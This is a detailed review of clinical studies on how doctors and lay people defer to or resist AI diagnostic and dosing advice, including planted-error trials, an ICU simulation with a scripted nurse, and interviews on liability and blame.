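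In August 2026 Orson Xu and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, ranging from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions from images. A wrong AI answer alone reduced lay participants' accuracy by 14.6%, while a wrong answer with an explanation from a language model reduced it by 21.1%, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). They also often became more confident in the wrong answer.

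The physicians did better, and their accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu's interpretation is that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence. Relatives deciding for a patient would mostly be lay users too, although they would be judging someone they know well rather than an unfamiliar skin lesion. If a fluent prediction of the patient's wishes affected them in the same way, they would be following it because it persuaded them, not because they felt pressured to.

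Citations produced the largest difference among the physicians. Chanda and colleagues built an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question and links its sources. They gave 16 questions to each of 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each physician answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

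| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-switch rate | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Correct-hold rate | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a source backed the AI's answer were much more willing to accept it, whether or not it was right. The two correct-hold rates are based on very few decisions, but their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (17% to 53% with a supportive source, 79% to 100% without). The comparison was not randomised, because the physicians themselves decided which sources were supportive, and someone who already found the AI's answer plausible may have read its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues tried to prevent this by repeating the instruction to judge the source separately from the answer above every rating.

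The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously. The AI was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters found a supportive source, compared with 65.8% on the others. A physician who simply copied the AI would have scored about 87.5% overall, higher than the group's 82.6%. These were multiple-choice questions with one best answer, which suit an AI better than a patient with several illnesses does. Even so, a low correct-hold rate is not enough to prove that people defer too much. If the physicians had followed the AI less, they would have kept some right answers but probably missed a larger number of corrections.

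### Trained doctors who could ignore the AI

Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong AI advice misleads doctors even when they have been trained in AI and can choose whether to consult it. Their randomised trial in Pakistan was reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group could get only error-free suggestions, while the other could get suggestions into which the researchers had deliberately inserted clinically significant errors. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the assessors who graded the answers did not know which group a physician was in.

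About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because the comparison includes physicians who never looked at the suggestions, the effect on those who read them was probably larger than the difference between the groups.

The voluntary design removes the pressure to use ChatGPT, but physicians may still feel pressure to follow its advice. Those who choose to consult it may do so because they are unsure, which would make them easier to persuade.

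*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial, tested whether warnings help. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy score and a traffic light for each case, both based on ratings from three other language models. The Second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

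The warnings may have worked simply by showing physicians which recommendations to check. They may also have made physicians more comfortable disagreeing, because a physician who rejects a recommendation marked in red can cite the warning as support. The trial measured only the quality of the physicians' reasoning, so it cannot separate these two effects. Even so, researchers measuring the pressure to follow a tool should keep such warnings the same in every group or vary them deliberately.

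### Advice before or after the doctor's own view

If doctors see the AI's answer first, they may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Gaube and colleagues raised this as a possible cause of the errors in their experiment. They pointed out that physicians normally review a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a customised version of GPT-4 helped 70 US physicians more when they saw its analysis before or after making their own. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other analysed each case with conventional resources, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answers. In both groups the AI also summarised where its analysis and the physician's agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when the AI came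 second and 85% when it came first.

The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher than the others, a significant difference. When physicians saw the AI second, scores for these decisions improved in 52 cases and fell in 12.

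Columbia DBMI reports that in a study by Xu and colleagues, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Even physicians did this, and the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. This finding is compatible with the study by Everett and colleagues, which used a system that scored 87% on its own, so moving closer to its answers would usually raise a physician's score. Moving closer does harm when the AI is wrong, so an experiment on advice order needs enough wrong recommendations to show both effects.

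Letting the doctor answer first creates a different problem if the AI can see the answer, because the AI may repeat it. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases for overlap between the physician's first three diagnoses and the AI's list, which was supposed to be independent. The AI's list included all three in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the physician did. Such repetition would leave fewer disagreements in which to observe pressure, and the agreement rate would look reassuringly high.

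### Time pressure and small shifts of opinion

A doctor on a busy shift has less time to check an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown to them. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

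In about 7% of assessments, wrong AI advice overturned an estimate that had been right. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it led the experts to rely more on the AI, which put their wrong estimates further from the true percentage. Nobody in the experiment expected them to agree with the AI more under the time limit, so less thorough checking is a more natural explanation for the added reliance than a stronger sense of duty to follow the AI. Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people's estimates vary from one week to another, and the experiment had no second round without AI to measure that variation.

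Percentages also let researchers measure partial compliance, which is hard to score when a doctor chooses between two treatments. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI's estimate is 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%. The weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are identical, because the denominator is then zero.

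Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way on average. In Rosbach and colleagues' own statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Experts relied on it less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone.

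A weight of 0.5 can be sensible, because the average of independent estimates from two equally good judges is usually better than either estimate alone. Like the correct-switch and correct-hold rates, the weight does not show why someone changed their estimate.

### Why the size of the effect varies so much

The results vary partly because the studies count different things. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 17 decisions. That is 2% of all 736 decisions, 18% of the 92 in which the AI was wrong, and 35% of the 48 in which the AI was wrong and the physician had begun with the right answer. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is a share of assessments. It falls within the 6% to 11% range in an earlier review that they cite, but it isn't comparable to the 60-point drop in the mammography experiment, which measures something different.

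The effect of wrong advice also depends on how difficult the case is. The largest gaps in the study by Gaube and colleagues came from X-rays with abnormalities where doctors are known to miss them, such as behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. On an easier case, participants did fairly well even with wrong advice. Doctors can more easily reject wrong advice when they can clearly see the right answer. Easy cases are therefore more useful than hard ones for studying pressure, because a doctor who follows wrong advice on an easy case is less likely to have been persuaded by it.

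The kind of error also matters. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study in which Yan Chen and colleagues had 10 readers interpret mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. When the AI raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases, up from 21% alone. The readers seemed able to dismiss a false mark but were more easily misled when the AI left a cancer unmarked.

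Eye-tracking cameras recorded that, on the cancers the AI had missed, the readers fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This drop is consistent with less careful searching, but it looks small beside the fall in the detection rate, which nearly halved. These averages cannot show whether a reader looked at the tumour and decided not to report it.

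The AI's error rate probably matters as well, though none of these experiments varied it while keeping everything else the same. It was 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment, 25% in the study by Gaube and colleagues and 50% in the trial of warnings. Participants who notice several mistakes may become more suspicious than doctors on a ward, where a good tool might go for weeks without an obvious error. Ten correct suggestions at the start, as in the mammography experiment, could make participants less suspicious.

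What participants knew or believed about AI also differed between studies. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists thought they were using a new AI product, most of Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians were unaware of demographic bias in AI, and Qazi and colleagues' physicians had spent 20 hours learning about AI. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a percentage from one of these groups will apply to its own staff.

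### Consequences and private beliefs

The participants in these experiments had little to lose by disagreeing with the AI, since no patient could die and no manager or lawyer would question their overrides. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that a web-based tool captures the risks of a decision poorly. The experiments are therefore most informative about persuasion and failure to check, which can do a great deal of damage on their own. If the consequences were real, doctors might defer more because they feared blame, or less because they checked more carefully.

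A randomised experiment published in July 2026 came closer to testing the effect of responsibility. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu gave 96 physicians in China ten written cases. The physicians made a first diagnosis, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then revise their answer. The experiment had four groups, which differed only in what the screen displayed about who was responsible for the decision. The design resembles Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with theatre tickets.

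Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility were right in 59.6% of cases, nearly the same as the control group's 59.2%. Accuracy was 49.6% among those told that doctors and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. It was 71.7% among those reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The shared-responsibility and reminder groups both revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so a higher revision count did not indicate whether a group was more or less accurate.

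Liu and Wu recognise that a statement on a screen cannot reproduce the prospect of a real complaint. They also did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, so there is no way to tell whether the statements put no pressure on the full-responsibility group or put pressure on it without affecting accuracy.

The planted-error experiments have the same gap. They record a final answer and sometimes a confidence rating, but seldom whether the doctor privately believes something else. Chanda and colleagues' data contain 50 decisions in which a physician was wrong, the AI was right and the physician judged that none of the AI's sources supported its answer. In 17 of them, the physician switched to the AI's answer anyway. The answer may have reminded some physicians of something they knew. Others may have thought the AI was probably right whatever its sources contained, or felt that they ought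 to follow it. Asking them privately which answer they now believed would have helped identify any who switched without being convinced.

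## An intensive care simulation in which a nurse argues with the doctor

Most doctors in the planted-error experiments worked alone at a screen, with nobody to question an override. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) added a nurse in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. At Imperial College London, they gave 38 intensive care doctors simulated patients with sepsis and AI advice that was sometimes dangerous. Once during the session, a member of the research team, playing a bedside nurse from a script, argued against the doctor's decision about that advice.

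### The simulated ward round

Each doctor saw six patients in a room set up like an intensive care bay, with a mannequin to examine, a monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. The doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's help. A large screen then showed the AI's suggested doses with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor answered the same questions again.

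The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI. Each doctor received four safe suggestions and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe so that doctors would start with some trust in the tool. The briefing described the AI as successful on past patient records but not yet evaluated on new patients. After the session, the researchers told the doctors that the suggestions were invented.

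Nobody knows the ideal doses for a particular patient with sepsis, so the researchers could not calculate correct-hold rates. Instead, they defined an unsafe suggestion as an extreme over- or underdose. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists the doses for all six patients. Doses for four of them appear below, with fluid in millilitres per hour and vasopressor in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

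| Patient | Safe suggestion | Unsafe suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 50 with pneumonia, early in treatment | Fluid 900, vasopressor 0 | Fluid 40, vasopressor 0 |
| Woman of 84 with a urinary infection, after 3.5 litres of fluid | Fluid 70, vasopressor 0.09 | Fluid 5, vasopressor 0.75 |
| Man of 63 after surgery for a perforated bowel, already on vasopressor at 0.34 | Fluid 236, vasopressor 0.38 | Fluid 20, vasopressor 0 |
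| Woman of 33 with infected, leaking heart valves | Fluid 30, vasopressor 0.02 | Fluid 278, vasopressor 0.47 |

The unsafe suggestion for the 84-year-old contained more than eight times as much vasopressor as the safe one. For the woman with damaged heart valves, a high dose of either treatment could add to the fluid already collecting in her lungs. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

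### Disagreeing with the AI and stopping it

After seeing the advice, the doctor rated how far they agreed with it on a five-point scale. They also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a system were about to give them to the patient automatically. The briefing explained the difference between the two questions, because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

Suppose a doctor would give the 84-year-old 120 ml of fluid an hour and the AI suggests 70. The doctor doubts that an hour at the lower rate will do any harm, so she lets it run. Nobody has pressured her. Such differences are probably common in sepsis care, since the doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. A researcher who counted it as deference every time a doctor disagreed with the AI's dose but let it run could end up mostly counting cases where the doctor found the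 dose acceptable.

The gap between the two answers is still a good place to look for pressure. A doctor who disagrees strongly, expects the dose to cause serious harm and still would not stop it is acting against their own judgement. Researchers would have to add a question about expected harm to identify such a doctor, and preferably ask it where the nurse can't hear.

The stop question also implies that the AI's treatment will go ahead unless somebody intervenes, as it would under the "soft" default that Howard and colleagues suggested for surrogates. With an ordinary decision support tool, nothing happens until the clinician gives an order, and a doctor may find it harder to halt a treatment than not to order it. On the other hand, no pump in the simulation was about to deliver anything, so doctors only had to say they would stop the treatment, which is easier than stopping it.

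### What the doctors stopped

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe suggestions and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 83% may be about a point too high, because the paper's separate rates for unsafe suggestions, 79% for junior doctors and 83% for senior ones, imply that they would stop 62 of the 76, or 81.6%. By either overall figure, they would have let through roughly one unsafe suggestion in six.

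The paper's abstract gives a more comforting figure of 92%, which includes doctors who asked for senior help without saying they would stop the treatment. It compares this with 29% for safe suggestions, which excludes such requests. Doctors asked for help after 36% of safe suggestions, so a comparable figure would be between 36% and 65%, depending on how often doctors who asked for help also said they would stop the treatment.

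Requests for senior help rose from 40% before the advice to 57% after an unsafe suggestion. Junior doctors asked 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. These requests are hard to classify as a sign of pressure, because asking for help is a sensible response to an alarming dose but also spares a junior doctor from having to overrule the AI themselves.

Counting a request as a rejection also assumes that a senior doctor is available and would reject the advice. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a small group of London intensive care doctors and nurses about a real sepsis tool. One doctor in the first year after medical school said they would follow the AI on a night shift only if its advice was sensible and matched their own view, and would still prefer a colleague's opinion.

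The doctors' prescriptions are less reassuring than their answers about stopping. They changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 cases. They changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after a safe suggestion and 0.08 after an unsafe one. The weight of advice, which is how far doctors moved towards a suggestion as a share of its distance from their original dose, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe suggestions. A doctor could therefore reject the AI's dose as dangerous and still move towards it. Most did not move far. Among the 19 doctors whom Nagendran and colleagues analysed, the final vasopressor dose was on average 0.30 away from the unsafe suggestion, compared with 0.04 from the safe one.

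In the case of the 84-year-old, the unsafe suggestion clearly shifted vasopressor doses, but no shift was apparent among doctors who had not asked for help. The AI seems to have influenced mainly doctors who were unsure. That looks more like persuasion than pressure, although a junior doctor can feel both unsure and pressured.

### What eye tracking added

The doctors wore glasses with cameras that recorded where they looked. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI screen about 960 times on average after an unsafe suggestion and about 700 times after a safe one. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, chart, monitor or patient after an unsafe suggestion.

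Festor and colleagues found no outward sign that the doctors were trying to work out why the advice was unsafe. The doctors may not have needed to, because the doses were extreme and they had just examined the patient. Studying the explanations might not have helped much either, since they were the same whether the suggestion was safe or unsafe. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations each when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the sample was too small to settle whether doctors really paid them more attention in the unsafe cases.

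Eye tracking could help researchers recognise when doctors fail to check a recommendation, since a doctor who accepts it without looking at the chart probably didn't compare the two. It is much less useful for distinguishing persuasion from pressure, because a persuaded doctor and a pressured one might both read the chart carefully. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong correlation between the number of fixations and how far doctors moved towards the AI's dose. Blink rate, which usually falls when people concentrate, didn't predict this shift any better.

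The doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. Researchers who ask clinicians about pressure should therefore compare the answers with what the clinicians do.

The equipment also limits where researchers can use this method. Each doctor carried a laptop in a backpack, connected to the glasses by a cable. Only 19 of the 38 doctors produced usable gaze data, and senior doctors made up 32% of those 19, compared with 55% of the full group. On a real ward, researchers would have to protect the privacy of the staff and patients in the recordings.

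### The nurse's arguments

The nurse challenged each doctor on one of the two unsafe suggestions. After the doctor said whether they would stop it, the nurse tried up to three times to change their mind. The script had two versions so that the nurse could argue against either decision.

| Subject | If the doctor would stop the AI | If the doctor would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | The AI has seen thousands more patients than we have | How do we know it has seen a patient like this one? |
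| New technology | Why have it if we don't make the most of it? | Do we really understand how it was made? |
| Legal risk | What if the family see that we went against the AI? | What if they see that we followed a computer over our own judgement? |

The AI's experience with thousands of patients is a reason to believe it, so a doctor who gives way on hearing about it may have been persuaded, even if too hastily. Deutsch and Gerard call this informational influence. The remark about making the most of new technology appeals instead to what a hospital expects of its staff.

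The legal question appeals to fear of blame, whether or not courts are harsh on doctors who overrule AI. It ends with "How protected or vulnerable would we be?", and the "we" implies that a doctor who persists risks the nurse's position as well as their own.

Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had said they would stop the unsafe suggestion but then agreed to let it go ahead. No doctor switched from allowing a dangerous dose to stopping it, despite the nurse's warnings.

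The behaviour of the two doctors who gave way comes close to deference against their own judgement. They had considered the advice dangerous enough to stop, and the nurse told them nothing new about the patient. But one or both may have decided that the AI was right. This could have been revealed by a private interview straight after the session, which the experiment did not include.

The researchers surveyed the doctors' attitudes to AI before the session. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, a copy of the study's registration, includes a plan to compare doctors who had positive attitudes with those who had negative ones. The questionnaire's eight statements about AI covered topics such as its benefits to the health service and the loss of doctors' skills. None was about whether the doctor would feel obliged to follow AI.

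Two additions would make the nurse's challenge more informative. Giving different doctors different arguments would show whether legal risk sways them more than the AI's experience does. The nurse could also ask a comparison group to reconsider without giving any argument, because some people change their answer when someone keeps asking whether they are sure.

### How much two doctors can show

Two out of 38 is 5.3%. The paper reports that 95% held firm, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 103%. The upper limit is impossibly high because the standard formula works badly when a sample is small and the result is close to 0% or 100%.

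An exact calculation avoids this problem and gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 17.7% for the true share of doctors who give way. If the true share were at the lower limit, the chance of seeing two or more of 38 doctors give way would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper limit, the chance of seeing two or fewer do so would also be 2.5%. The result is therefore compatible with almost no doctors giving way, and also with more than one in six doing so.

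Thirty-eight is also too large a denominator. The nurse argued for following the unsafe suggestion only if the doctor had first chosen to stop it, and argued against following it otherwise, so only doctors who had chosen to stop it could give way to an argument for following it. Festor and colleagues do not report how many of the 38 had chosen to stop it, but their other figures give a minimum. If the doctors would have stopped 62 of the 76 unsafe suggestions, they would have let 14 through. Even if all 14 were among the 38 challenged cases, the other 24 doctors must have chosen to stop the AI before the nurse spoke.

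| Doctors who first chose to stop the AI | Share who gave way | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 38, if all of them did | 5.3% | 0.6% to 17.7% |
| 31, if the overall rate of 81.6% applied | 6.5% | 0.8% to 21.4% |
| 24, the lowest possible number | 8.3% | 1.0% to 27.0% |

The correct denominator would raise the estimate a little and widen the interval. The team has put its data online, so readers should be able to find the actual number.

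Both of the doctors who gave way were junior, but two people are too few to show that junior doctors are easier to sway. About 17 of the 38 doctors were junior, so even if seniority made no difference, there would be about a 19% chance that both were junior. To estimate a rate of around 5% to within three percentage points, researchers would need about 200 doctors who had first chosen to override the AI.

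### What would differ on a real ward

The nurse in the simulation had no authority over the doctor and no working relationship with them. A consultant who supervises the doctor, or a manager who reviews logged overrides, could exert much more pressure. The doctor had also stated a decision just before the nurse began to argue, which may have strengthened the doctor's resistance, as it did for Deutsch and Gerard's students.

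The briefing gave the doctors another reason to resist, because anyone who wanted to overrule the AI could point out that nobody had tested it prospectively. Doctors lose that excuse when a hospital introduces a tool after successful trials, which also strengthens Partridge and colleagues' argument that accurate tools create a duty to follow them.

Nagendran and colleagues used extreme doses to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice, because doctors would probably accept a dose more often if it were only somewhat too high. Extreme doses also make pressure easier to study, as easy cases do in planted-error experiments, because doctors who give way are less likely to have been persuaded. With borderline doses, more doctors might give way to the nurse, but it would be harder to tell why.

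Most of these differences suggest that doctors would defer more on a real ward. The doctors in the simulation also had no other patients to attend to and no time limit. However, nobody could harm the mannequin, and a doctor with a real patient at risk might resist the nurse more firmly.

The simulation also changed who controls the dose. Intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the bedside nurse adjust the drugs to reach it. Micocci and colleagues found that only experienced nurses adjust vasopressors, within limits set by the prescription. On many wards, then, the nurse might have to decide from hour to hour whether to follow the AI, and a doctor who favoured the tool would have the authority to press the nurse to follow it. The experiment did not test pressure from doctors on nurses.

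Researchers at Imperial also planned separate studies of the AI Clinician, a real tool that learned from patient records to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses. In the first, a passive evaluation listed in the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, off-duty clinicians saw batches of patient data with the names removed, so the tool could not influence anyone's care. This design can check whether the advice is safe, but not whether the staff treating a patient would feel free to reject it.

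ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next step, running the tool in real time at actual patients' bedsides in four intensive care units. Researchers there could record each override and privately ask the clinician whether anyone, or anything about the tool, had made it hard to disagree.

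## Simulated consultations followed by interviews

Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a British project run by researchers from York and Bradford, interviewed its doctors straight after each simulated case, unlike the intensive care simulation. The white paper *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports the results. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against legal claims, funded the work through its foundation.

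### Six ways of using an AI

Twenty-one hospital doctors took part, from trainees with two years' experience in their specialty to consultants. The diabetes doctors decided whether to start a patient on insulin, and the obstetricians decided whether to advise a caesarean section. Each doctor worked through three cases in about two hours, usually with an actor as the patient. The team compared six arrangements.

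| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Holds an ordinary consultation |
| Bare recommendation | Recommends a treatment | Accepts or replaces it after talking to the patient |
| Information only | Shows risks and other relevant data | Talks to the patient and decides |
| Recommendation with information | Shows the data and recommends a treatment | Talks to the patient and decides |
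| Chatbot that agrees a plan | Talks to the patient and settles on a decision | Signs it off, or rejects it and sees the patient |
| Chatbot that briefs the doctor | Talks to the patient, then passes on the conversation with a recommendation | Talks to the patient and decides |

Each specialty had three cases. In the first, the AI's advice matched clinical guidance. In the second, it contradicted guidance, for example by suggesting a vaginal birth for a woman whose vertical scar from an earlier delivery at 26 weeks was an established reason to avoid one. In the third, the right course was unclear, and the AI offered only one of the possible treatments.

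The study used the Wizard of Oz method, in which participants believe they are using a real system, but researchers have written its outputs in advance. The doctors opened a mock patient record resembling those in British hospitals and clicked a button to see the AI's output. According to the University of York's *Doctor Says No* (2024), they learned only afterwards that the AI was not real. *Development and Translation of Human-AI Interaction Models into Working Prototypes* (Hussain, Iacovides and Lawton, 2024) describes how clinicians, patient representatives and specialists in AI safety and interface design helped create the arrangements and the screens.

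The method lets researchers study pressure from a tool nobody has built yet and choose exactly where it goes wrong. But a doctor has no history with an invented tool. On a ward, some of the pressure might come from having seen the AI proved right the month before, or from knowing the hospital paid for it, and a two-hour session can reproduce little of that.

The design also combines six cases with six arrangements, so the 63 consultations averaged fewer than two for each of the 36 combinations. That is enough to collect a range of reactions, but not nearly enough to show which arrangement leads to better decisions.

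### How interviews become findings

After each case, the doctor answered a few fixed questions about their immediate reactions, and the actor filled in a survey. In a longer interview at the end, the doctor could compare the arrangements and talk more freely. They could also explain their decisions further in a debrief. Independent clinicians later read transcripts of the consultations and judged the decisions, as expert witnesses might in a negligence case.

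The team used thematic analysis on the interviews. In this method, researchers attach a short label, or code, to each relevant passage, group related codes into themes, and check the themes against the transcripts. One doctor said of the consultation without AI that "there was freedom when I didn't have the box". A researcher might code this as "freer without the AI" and group it with remarks about feeling pushed. The team placed the doctor's remark under "algorithmic deference", one of seven subthemes.

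A theme shows that an idea came up and seemed important to the analysts, not how many people hold it. The analysts' expectations can affect what they notice. Before analysing the interviews, the Shared CAIRE team had published its argument that AI exposes clinicians to unfair blame, so it was primed to notice remarks about blame. Other researchers could check whether this affected the themes by coding the same transcripts without knowing the argument.

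### What the doctors said about disagreeing

The clearest report of pressure came from a diabetes doctor who had read a chatbot's conversation with a lorry driver: "I did feel slightly under pressure to make a decision to start insulin". Without the AI, the doctor would probably have felt more comfortable continuing with changes to diet and exercise. But this was the case in which the AI's advice matched clinical guidance, so if the doctor gave way, the pressure may have improved the treatment. A study that measured pressure only where the AI was wrong would have missed this example.

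Other doctors described different reactions. An obstetrician who saw the AI recommend a vaginal birth for the woman with the vertical scar began to second-guess their own view. This was doubt about the facts, and it would have been persuasion if it had changed the doctor's mind. A diabetes doctor felt guilty and exposed by the AI's output, as if they ought to have known better, but still fundamentally disagreed with it. This doctor's private belief did not change, but disagreeing was unpleasant.

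Lawton and colleagues discuss all three under algorithmic deference. A measure of pressure needs to separate them, because better information about the tool's accuracy might help the obstetrician but would do little for the doctor who felt guilty. The interviews at least make that possible.

The white paper contrasts this unease with an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, in which 54% were confident that they could ignore an AI recommendation they disagreed with. Both findings may be true. A doctor can be confident of overruling an AI in general, feel shaken when it contradicts them in front of a patient, and still overrule it.

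### Information instead of a recommendation

The doctors generally preferred the AI to show information, such as the risk that the womb would tear during labour, without telling them what to do. Several said that a recommendation alone made a difficult decision look clear-cut. They also doubted that the AI's recommendations accounted for the patient's wishes. In one case, the patient wanted a caesarean because her last delivery had been traumatic, and the AI had not taken that into account.

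On this basis, and because of the legal position, Lawton and colleagues recommend that AI tools give clinicians information but no recommendations until the UK reforms its product liability law. A doctor who receives only risk figures has no recommendation to overrule, so a lawyer cannot later ask why they rejected one.

The interviews support this less firmly than the white paper suggests. Each doctor tried only three of the six arrangements, so many could not compare a bare recommendation with information alone. One doctor who tried the bare recommendation trusted it most because it gave the least information. The white paper also attributes the remark about feeling guilty and exposed to a consultation in which the AI gave only information. If that label is correct, doctors can feel pressured by figures too, since showing a much higher risk for one option more or less amounts to recommending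 the other.

The doctors' preference for the information-only tool also doesn't measure the pressure they feel. They may like it because it saves them from looking up statistics, which several mentioned. To find out whether it reduces deference, researchers would have to give some doctors a wrong conclusion as a recommendation and others the same conclusion as risk figures, then compare what the doctors did with what they privately believed.

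### Who would take the blame

Every doctor said that they would be liable if a patient came to harm after a consultation involving AI, though one made an exception for cases where the AI read the notes, talked to the patient and made the decision without any clinician taking part. That situation never arose in the simulations, because every doctor whose patient had agreed a plan with the chatbot chose to see the patient before approving the plan.

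The actors held the clinician responsible in 60% to 91% of consultations, depending on the arrangement. They blamed the patient less often and the AI least. The independent clinicians were more divided. They named the clinician in 30 of their 67 answers (45%). Another 18 answers fell under "other", including seven in which they said responsibility depended on the type of harm and four in which they named the hospital trust.

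Doctors outside the project have similar fears. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists worried about the legal risk of acting against an AI recommendation. One also thought that a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would be at fault if the patient died by suicide. The Shared CAIRE obstetrician who had second-guessed their view similarly predicted that an expert panel would blame a doctor for being misled by the AI's bad advice.

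Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, explain why clinicians could be blamed when AI tools contribute to harm. A liability sink is a clinician who absorbs liability for a system that other people designed, approved and bought. They compare the clinician to a driver who must take over at once from a self-driving system. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

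The explanation rests on whom an injured patient in England or Wales would choose to sue. Suing the software company means finding and proving a defect in an opaque system, which is slow and expensive. Software appears not to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 unless it comes with hardware, and a product is assessed under the Act in the condition in which it was supplied, so later updates do not count. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The hospital will usually pay, because employers are liable for their staff's negligence, but the claim still depends on finding the doctor at fault. The doctor could try to recover a share from the company, but would face the same problems of proof, and the company's contract may rule out such a claim.

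This argument explains why doctors might resent an AI tool or switch it off, but not why they would defer to it. If a doctor is liable whether they follow the AI or overrule it, liability gives them no reason to prefer either. They would feel pressure to follow it only if overruling it brought more blame than following it when the patient is harmed. The questions to the actors and independent clinicians were about who would be responsible, not which choice would look worse, so they did not test for this difference in blame.

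The project's patient panel reviewed the written cases and thought a doctor would be blamed for harm whether they had followed or rejected the AI's suggestion, but particularly if they had rejected it. Panel members also expected to lose confidence in a doctor who disagreed with the AI. The team cites mock-jury research with similar findings.

Doctors can avoid a patient's reaction to the AI by not mentioning it. In 41 of the 53 consultations with an actor (77%), the actor reported that the doctor had not mentioned the AI. The true rate of non-disclosure was probably a little lower, because the 53 seem to include consultations without AI. The white paper says that disclosure was more common in diabetes (28 of 35) than in obstetrics (13 of 18), but those figures add up to the 41 cases of non-disclosure. The wording therefore looks reversed, and doctors apparently disclosed the AI in 7 of 35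 diabetes consultations and 5 of 18 obstetric ones.

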